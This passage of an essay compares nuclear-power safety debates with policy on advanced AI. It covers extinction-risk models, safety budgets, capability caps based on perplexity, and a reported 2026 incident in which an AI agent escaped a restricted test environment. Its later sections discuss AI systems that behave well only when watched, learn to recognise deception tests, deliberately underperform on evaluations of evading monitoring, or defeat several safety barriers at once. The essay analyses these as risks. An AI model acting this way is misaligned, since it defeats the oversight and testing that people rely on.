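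Crawford's worry is a mild version of the dial theory, since he expects a specific proposal to turn into a general one once it enters politics. He supports this with his impression of the AI debate, which is weak evidence. His remedy is to ask people who want to steer to be more specific, which differs from the remedy Mowshowitz attributes to Cowen and Andreessen.

### From description to advice

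The claim that politics has one dial describes how politics works. Whether people should argue as if it does is a separate question, and the answer depends on what people lose by keeping quiet.

Suppose an engineer finds a fault in the emergency cooling of 100 reactors. Repairing it would cut the yearly accident risk at each from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. If an accident costs $100 billion, the repair avoids $900 million of expected harm a year. The engineer can go public, with one of two results. Either the owners make the repair and nothing else changes, or people hear only that reactors are dangerous, nobody repairs anything, and a utility builds a coal plant instead of a reactor. On the figures used earlier, a large coal plant does about $2.8 billion of harm a year. Let *q* be the chance of the good result. In billions of dollars, the warning is worthwhile if

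*q* × 0.9 > (1 − *q*) × 2.8

so *q* has to be above about 76%. An engineer who doubts that the public can handle detail has a real reason to say nothing, even though the fault is serious and the warning is true.

But a public that reacts so bluntly to a warning would also react bluntly to an accident. Suppose a meltdown would lead utilities to build 20 coal plants instead of reactors and run them for 20 years. That adds about $1.1 trillion to the cost of the accident, which makes the repair worth about $11 billion a year. The engineer should now speak out if *q* is above about 20%. These numbers are invented, but whenever politics has only one dial, accidents turn it too, so preventing them is more important.

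A private warning would avoid the problem if the owners acted on it. Private talks between regulators and engineers seem to have worked well enough in France, but in the United States the Atomic Energy Commission's attempts to avoid public alarm about emergency cooling helped its critics. A private warning also gives owners less reason to act, because outsiders don't know what they have refused to do.

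It also matters whether people keep quiet or say things they know to be false. An expert who declines to discuss a risk loses little trust if the reason comes out later, but an official who says masks don't work and then says they do will find it harder to persuade people next time. Mowshowitz's complaint about Cowen and Andreessen is of the second kind, since he objects to bad arguments but not to silence. He suggests that Cowen, who has said he is tired of talking about extinction, simply decline to discuss it.

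The advice also fails when no setting of the dial would provide the remedy. Mowshowitz imagines that Covid had a 50% chance of mutating into something that could wipe out humanity unless people suppressed it worldwide. Slightly stricter lockdowns would hardly have helped. The world would have needed a bold research programme and real suppression, and someone would have had to ask for them specifically. The warning about sticking valves that Three Mile Island's operators never received was a smaller remedy of this kind.

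Some people in the nuclear industry did behave as if there were one dial. Lidsky accused companies of keeping quiet about safer reactors, and managers at Fukushima avoided visible safety improvements. Those managers were trying to protect public opinion of nuclear power, but the flood damaged it far more than a higher sea wall could have.

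## Applying the argument to advanced AI

AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any intellectual work a person can, and then superintelligence, which would far outperform people. Supporters expect such systems to cure diseases and make people much richer. Many researchers, including some who run these companies, also think such systems could kill everyone. As with reactors, people have to weigh a large benefit against a disaster whose probability nobody can measure, and they have taken some of the same positions.

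Both views of risk seem plausible for AI. A model that is better at finding flaws in software is also better at attacking it, so safety seems to trade off against progress. But a model that reliably does what its user meant is both safer and more useful, so a company that learns to build one has cut risk without giving up progress.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

In 2023 the economist Charles Jones published a model that treats AI as a choice between growth and survival. People can use a powerful AI for as many years as they like and then stop. In each year of use, consumption grows at a rate *g*, and there is a chance *δ* that the AI kills everyone. If consumption starts at 1 and people use the AI for *T* years, they end with consumption *c* = e^(*gT*) and survive with probability e^(−*δT*). They choose *T* to maximise

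e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*)

where *u*(*c*) is the value of being alive with consumption *c*. One more year of use adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little extra consumption. It costs *δ* × *u*(*c*), because extinction destroys everything people have. They should stop when the gain equals the cost, which happens when

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today. It rises as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more.

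Suppose *g* is 10% and *δ* is 1%, so *g*/*δ* is 10. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the left side equals 6 + ln(*c*), which reaches 10 when *c* is about 55. People should then use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *δ* is 2%, *g*/*δ* is only 5, and a year of life is already worth more than that, so they should never switch the AI on.

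Economists often assume that wellbeing levels off faster than this. The last two rows of the table use a common version of that assumption, and the final row also applies the formula to an AI that engineers have made ten times safer.

| What each doubling of consumption adds to wellbeing | Extinction risk per year of use | Years of use | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
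| The same amount | 1% | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| The same amount | 2% | 0 | Today's | 0% |
| Half as much as the last | 1% | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| Half as much as the last | 0.1% | 27 | 14 times today's | 2.6% |

In the model, making the AI ten times safer cuts the total risk by less than half, because people respond by using it about six times as long. They behave like Peltzman's drivers, but here they are right to do so because the model assumes that they know the risk and bear all of it themselves.

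Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates. They are then risking years of life to gain more years, so becoming richer no longer makes them more cautious. Halving a person's yearly chance of dying doubles how long they can expect to live. Someone who cared only about their own lifespan might therefore accept nearly a 50% chance of immediate death in exchange for that halving, but would accept far less risk if they also cared about future generations.

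Risk in the model is almost purely a single dial, because the only choice is how long to use the AI and nobody can change *δ*. The results also depend heavily on *δ*. Raising it from 1% to 2% changes the recommended use from forty years to none, and no available evidence can distinguish between those two values.

### When a safety budget is a useful idea

In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit, describes a model in which a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Someone who wants more safety can use engineering to invent safety techniques that sacrifice less usefulness, which moves the frontier between safety and usefulness. They can also persuade the developer to sacrifice more, which Shlegeris calls increasing the safety budget.

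He first used the model for a developer who shares his worries but is in a hurry, perhaps because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. For such a developer, being useful can mean preventing someone else's AI from causing a catastrophe. The developer is then trading one risk against another, as a utility may do when it gives up on a reactor and builds a coal plant instead. The model also fits a company whose safety-minded employees can threaten to quit and can choose which measures to demand. In both cases, someone who understands the risk picks the measures that reduce it most for their cost, as the marginal-cost rule recommends.

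The model implies that making a developer more capable will lead it to spend more on safety, if each further gain in speed matters less to it than the last. Shlegeris thinks this effect is weaker than it sounds, because advances at one company soon spread to its competitors.

He says the model fails when a company takes safety measures to satisfy people whose beliefs or priorities differ from those of the person using the model. Suppose a company faces an 8% chance of an AI takeover and will accept a slowdown of up to 10%. Tighter limits on what its AI agents can do inside the company would slow it by 5% and halve the risk. A large public testing programme would slow it by 10% and cut the risk by a fifth. A company that wants to reduce the risk would choose the tighter limits, which bring it down to 4%. A company that mainly wants to reassure politicians may choose the testing programme,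 which leaves the risk at 6.4% and uses up all the slowdown the company will accept. If a researcher then halved the slowdown caused by the tighter limits, that company's risk would not fall.

Shlegeris gives several ways this can happen. Employees may protest about the wrong things. Outside assessors may concentrate on dangers they can explain to an important audience. Legislators have to choose specific measures in advance, partly based on how easy they are to check, while companies lobby to change the wording. Reactor regulators had a similar problem with the sudden pipe break. It was easy to define, so owners prepared for it at every plant, while stuck valves got too little attention.

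A legal cap on the yearly probability of an AI takeover would avoid this, because each company could look for the cheapest way to meet it. Shlegeris doubts that governments will set one. He expects companies to impose yearly risks of something like 10% or 20%, and thinks a government that agreed with him would do something much more drastic than argue over a cap. He would also almost certainly distrust a company's assessment that it met such a cap.

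He thinks the cases where the model fails may matter more than those where it works. That is a good reason to judge a safety technique partly by whether it still works when the company using it cares little about safety. It also weakens the case for engineering, because a better technique reduces risk only if someone chooses it for the right reasons.

### Compton's limit and the refinery

In a December 2025 essay, the former ExxonMobil engineer writing for MIRI places AI on a risk matrix, a grid that refineries use to sort dangers by likelihood and severity. Managers may tolerate a risk in the orange zone for a while if they watch it closely and schedule repairs, but they may shut down the whole plant over a risk in the red zone.

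The engineer takes the likelihood of human extinction from a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. The lower figure is about 17,000 times Arthur Compton's limit of 3 in 1,000,000 for igniting the atmosphere. It is also higher than NASA's official limit for a single mission, which is a 1-in-270 chance of killing a crew of volunteers.

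The engineer admits that the comparison is crude. It compares the total risk from a field with limits that usually apply to one project or one year, and it ignores the benefits of AI. Spread evenly over 50 years, the 5% would be 1 in 1,000 a year, still more than 300 times Compton's limit. A more serious problem is that the numbers come from different kinds of evidence. Compton's colleagues understood the physics well enough to calculate whether the air would burn, while the AI experts were guessing. The survey is therefore good evidence that many experts are worried, but weak evidence of how large the risk is.

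Compton's limit is also less strict than it sounds. With about 8 billion people alive, a 3-in-1,000,000 chance of killing everyone is 24,000 expected deaths. Valued at $14.2 million each, those deaths are a loss of about $340 billion, before counting future generations. So someone who weighs risks against benefits would still have a large expected loss to consider, even at a risk that an engineer might call close to zero.

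In the essay, the engineer also guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that massive investment in research on controlling AI would cut it by another factor of 10. Starting from 5%, this leaves a residual risk between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000, which is 17 to 170 times Compton's limit. The engineer doesn't think people can reach that limit and knew of no major AI company that had published its own estimate of residual risk.

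According to the essay, companies in mature industries don't begin an operation unless they can guarantee its safety at the required level. On the engineering view, then, engineers should refuse to switch on an advanced AI system if nobody knows how to make it safe enough, which differs from the recommendation for airliners.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI, wants to write this attitude into law. He would require developers of powerful systems to give numerical guarantees, showing that the chance of major harm was below a level set by regulators. He would also cap computing power. One version of his plan limits training to 10^27 arithmetic operations and a running system to 10^20 operations a second. Governments would not allow systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent until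 someone could make them safe.

Aguirre thinks narrower tools could provide most of the benefits people want from AI, so he expects society to lose little under this policy. If he is right, a different kind of AI would correspond to Plant B, the much safer redesign in the first section. His caps use a quantity that officials can measure, but the guarantees need a method for calculating the risk. Developing such a method for reactors took decades of data on pumps and valves, and the results are still uncertain.

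### When nobody can write the specification

Some researchers think AI developers could already borrow methods from other industries. Joshua Achiam, who became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in 2021 that rejecting other fields' best practices was "one of the dumbest mistakes" he had seen smart people make. He later imagined hundreds of pages specifying how an AI should behave in each use and how much error would be tolerable.

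Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, replied in February 2026 with *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* It describes how his former colleagues at an engineering firm built equipment that had to work in extreme places, including a sensor for a spacecraft that flew into the Sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what the sensor had to measure and what heat and radiation it would be exposed to. They had a model that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts. Their tests produced many measurements, so that any disagreement with the model would reveal something they had missed.

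Byrnes thinks an AGI would not meet the first of these conditions. He imagines one that could build a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud-computing business, because Bezos and his employees had not yet invented one. An AGI would be valuable because it could do things nobody had thought of, so its makers could not list the right behaviour in advance.

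He thinks a list of forbidden acts doesn't help much either. If the AI follows the letter of the list, it will find loopholes however long the list is. "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages if the AI followed the spirit of the list, but nobody knows how to make an AI do that reliably.

Byrnes still considers the engineers' methods the bare minimum when a system has to work the first time, as the sensor did when it entered the Sun's atmosphere. He argues that the first AGIs with a chance to take power permanently will also have to behave well without a rehearsal. But he admits that he doesn't know how to apply the methods to them, and he suspects that a specification would have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions. He and Achiam both admire high-reliability engineering, but they disagree about whether it is available for AI yet.

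Readers of the essay offered more modest ways to use it. One suggested making a model 99.99% reliable at resisting particular attacks, then building larger systems from reliable parts. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. Another reader recommended methods from industrial safety that specify only the outcomes to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. For example, if lightning must not hit a piece of equipment, its designer would make sure nobody left it outside in a storm.

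A third reader pointed out that companies will run many AIs at once. If 0.1% of them behave badly, the rest could catch them, as reliable institutions manage unreliable people. Like any redundancy, this depends on failures being independent. Copies of one model share the same training, so whatever makes one copy overlook a dangerous act may make the others overlook it too, and a thousand copies may be little better than one if most failures are shared.

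In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online resources, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further than Byrnes's essay. They think extinction would be the normal result of building superintelligence with present methods, rather than an unlikely extreme outcome. On that view, an engineer who adds safeguards to reduce the risk has misunderstood the problem, because the basic design doesn't work.

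In Jones's model, with 10% growth and a year of life worth six years of consumption, people should not use the AI if the yearly risk is above about 1.7%. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the risk far higher, and if they are right, the model supports their conclusion. Their disagreement with those who would continue is therefore mostly about the size of the risk, and someone who accepts their estimate can reject superintelligence by ordinary weighing of its benefits against that risk.

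### Treating AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this debate gives too much weight to superintelligence. They argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity. Companies need years to reorganise their work around a new technology, and regulation slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, society would have time to find problems and respond even if models improve quickly.

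Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to guide policy, which would rule out both Jones's calculation and the risk matrix. They favour resilience, meaning measures that limit damage and help people recover whichever danger turns out to be real. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, for example, nothing in the request shows whether it is for advertising or fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on email filters, browser warnings and other defences that also work against human fraudsters. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies, because everyone would then depend on those companies' models and be exposed to the same flaws.

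They are more optimistic than Byrnes about existing engineering methods. A company can limit an AI system's permissions, monitor it, keep records and install a way to stop it, even without understanding everything inside the model. These measures would reduce many everyday risks at low cost, so they are worth taking even if superintelligence is also a danger.

Resilience depends on people surviving their mistakes, as Wildavsky's trial and error did. If AI spreads slowly and no single system can do irreversible damage, Narayanan and Kapoor's approach should work well. If a system could acquire enough power before others noticed, filters and warnings would come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor think human institutions can keep even very capable systems from getting that much power, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a much more intelligent system would find a way around those institutions. Neither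 side can settle this by citing the record of earlier technologies, because they disagree about whether AI will resemble those technologies.

### A proposal for an actual dial

By autumn 2026 some people at AI companies were proposing a direct limit on capability. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. His essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). In October, after a conference of AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders in Berkeley, Newton described growing interest in limiting how smart a language model may be (*Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, 2026).

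In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which contains the same information.

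OpenAI also published its own scores. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the logarithmic scale and that the newest models score below 0.8. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to pass them until they understand their models better and have better tools to monitor them.

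On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned this into a broader proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but supports limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

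That is too dismissive, because a measure and a published record give others something to negotiate over, although a limit with no number or inspector doesn't yet constrain anyone.

The proposal resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's 1971 limits on reactor heat, which the NRC later considered relaxing after research showed that reactors could safely produce more power. OpenAI's plan is similar. At any moment it works as a dial, with a company giving up capability for safety, but the company can earn a higher setting by improving its safeguards. A limit like this could encourage engineering if companies know what evidence would raise it.

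The choice of perplexity as the measure is harder to defend. Companies train models in two stages, and perplexity measures only the first, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and the training process rewards good results. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the data, publishes the equivalent figures for Anthropic, and says perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

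The first is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that Kaplan compares OpenAI models using a combined capability score. GPT-4o and the later o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 were 22 points apart despite having roughly the same loss.

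Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit on these scores set just beyond GPT-4's in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time. Mowshowitz also warns that models from different companies may be hard to compare, because they divide text into pieces differently and train on different data.

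Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its score gets worse while its abilities stay the same. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to any text that contains one, but it could still be as capable as any other model.

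The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training, and he says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. If he is right, a limit meant to make AI safer could lead companies to use a riskier method.

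Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. He took 19 models that anyone can download and used their perplexity and release date to predict their capability scores. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. Progress under the cap would therefore continue at about 52% of its uncapped speed (with a 95% range of 35% to 75%).

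Ivanov doubts that the result applies to the leading companies, whose models can't be downloaded. Under a cap, these companies might also improve their models faster than the result suggests, since they would put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict. He therefore treats halving the speed of improvement as the most a cap could achieve. That could still be valuable if people used the extra time to improve monitoring.

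Kaplan's criticisms apply most strongly to a limit based on perplexity alone, which is not quite what Pachocki proposed. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are more closely related to the dangers that worry him, especially AI that improves itself without human oversight. But they are harder to obtain, and a model might deliberately do badly on a test of its ability to evade monitoring. A regulator who used all of them would have several dials, as reactor regulators did.

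### How far the nuclear comparison goes

People who think excessive caution ruined nuclear power often fear that the same will happen to AI. The comparison partly holds, since reactor regulators found it much easier to tighten a rule than to relax it. Altman and Brockman expect their limits to loosen as safeguards improve, but "sufficient" safeguards could become as open-ended as the "reasonably achievable" standard for radiation doses. An unnecessary limit that lasted ten years would also do more harm in a field that changes this quickly. Companies could reduce that danger by agreeing in advance which test results would lead them to raise each limit.

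For now, though, companies set most of these limits for themselves and compete with one another, so they may be tempted to loosen them too soon. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated reactors. OpenAI says that in September it paused work on its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. It says the pause hurt its competitive position, and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

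Fear could also spread from one use of AI to another, as Clara Collier thinks it spread from nuclear weapons to nuclear power. A public frightened of superintelligence might oppose software that reads medical scans. Mowshowitz's dial theory would predict this. A limit that applied only to the most capable general models would not affect such software, but voters might not distinguish it from those models.

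The comparison is much weaker for the hazard itself, because an AI model, unlike a valve, may behave well only when it is being watched. The engineer writing for MIRI distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice during normal work, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tire. AI developers set traps to see whether a model will deceive them. If they then train the model to pass those tests, it may learn to be honest, or it may learn to recognise the tests and deceive more carefully, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

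This also undermines the usual risk calculation for several barriers, which assumes that they fail independently. A capable system with a harmful goal could look for a moment when all the barriers were weak, or for one trick that defeated them all. Nuclear engineers also plan for intelligent opponents, such as saboteurs, but with advanced AI the opponent could be the system that the barriers are meant to contain.

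Nuclear power's worst accidents were also recoverable. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima did great damage, but engineers studied all three and changed other reactors. People can learn from small AI failures too, such as the escape that led to OpenAI's pause. Byrnes doubts that they can learn enough this way. He writes that someone who fears a bomb will ignite the atmosphere gains nothing by first testing one a tenth as powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that AI failures will mostly be local and recoverable, in which case the history of reactors, or even of aircraft, is a better guide than the bomb.

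Finally, nuclear engineers had a theory of how reactors fail. They could calculate how much decay heat a core would produce a day after shutdown and how hot the fuel would get without cooling, so they knew how a limit on power related to the danger. Perplexity has no known connection of this kind. Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

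Before the 1986 tests in Idaho, researchers could calculate how the reactor's temperatures would change when the pumps lost power. AI developers can test whether a model misbehaves in a particular situation, but they can't similarly calculate what a much more capable model would do in a new situation.
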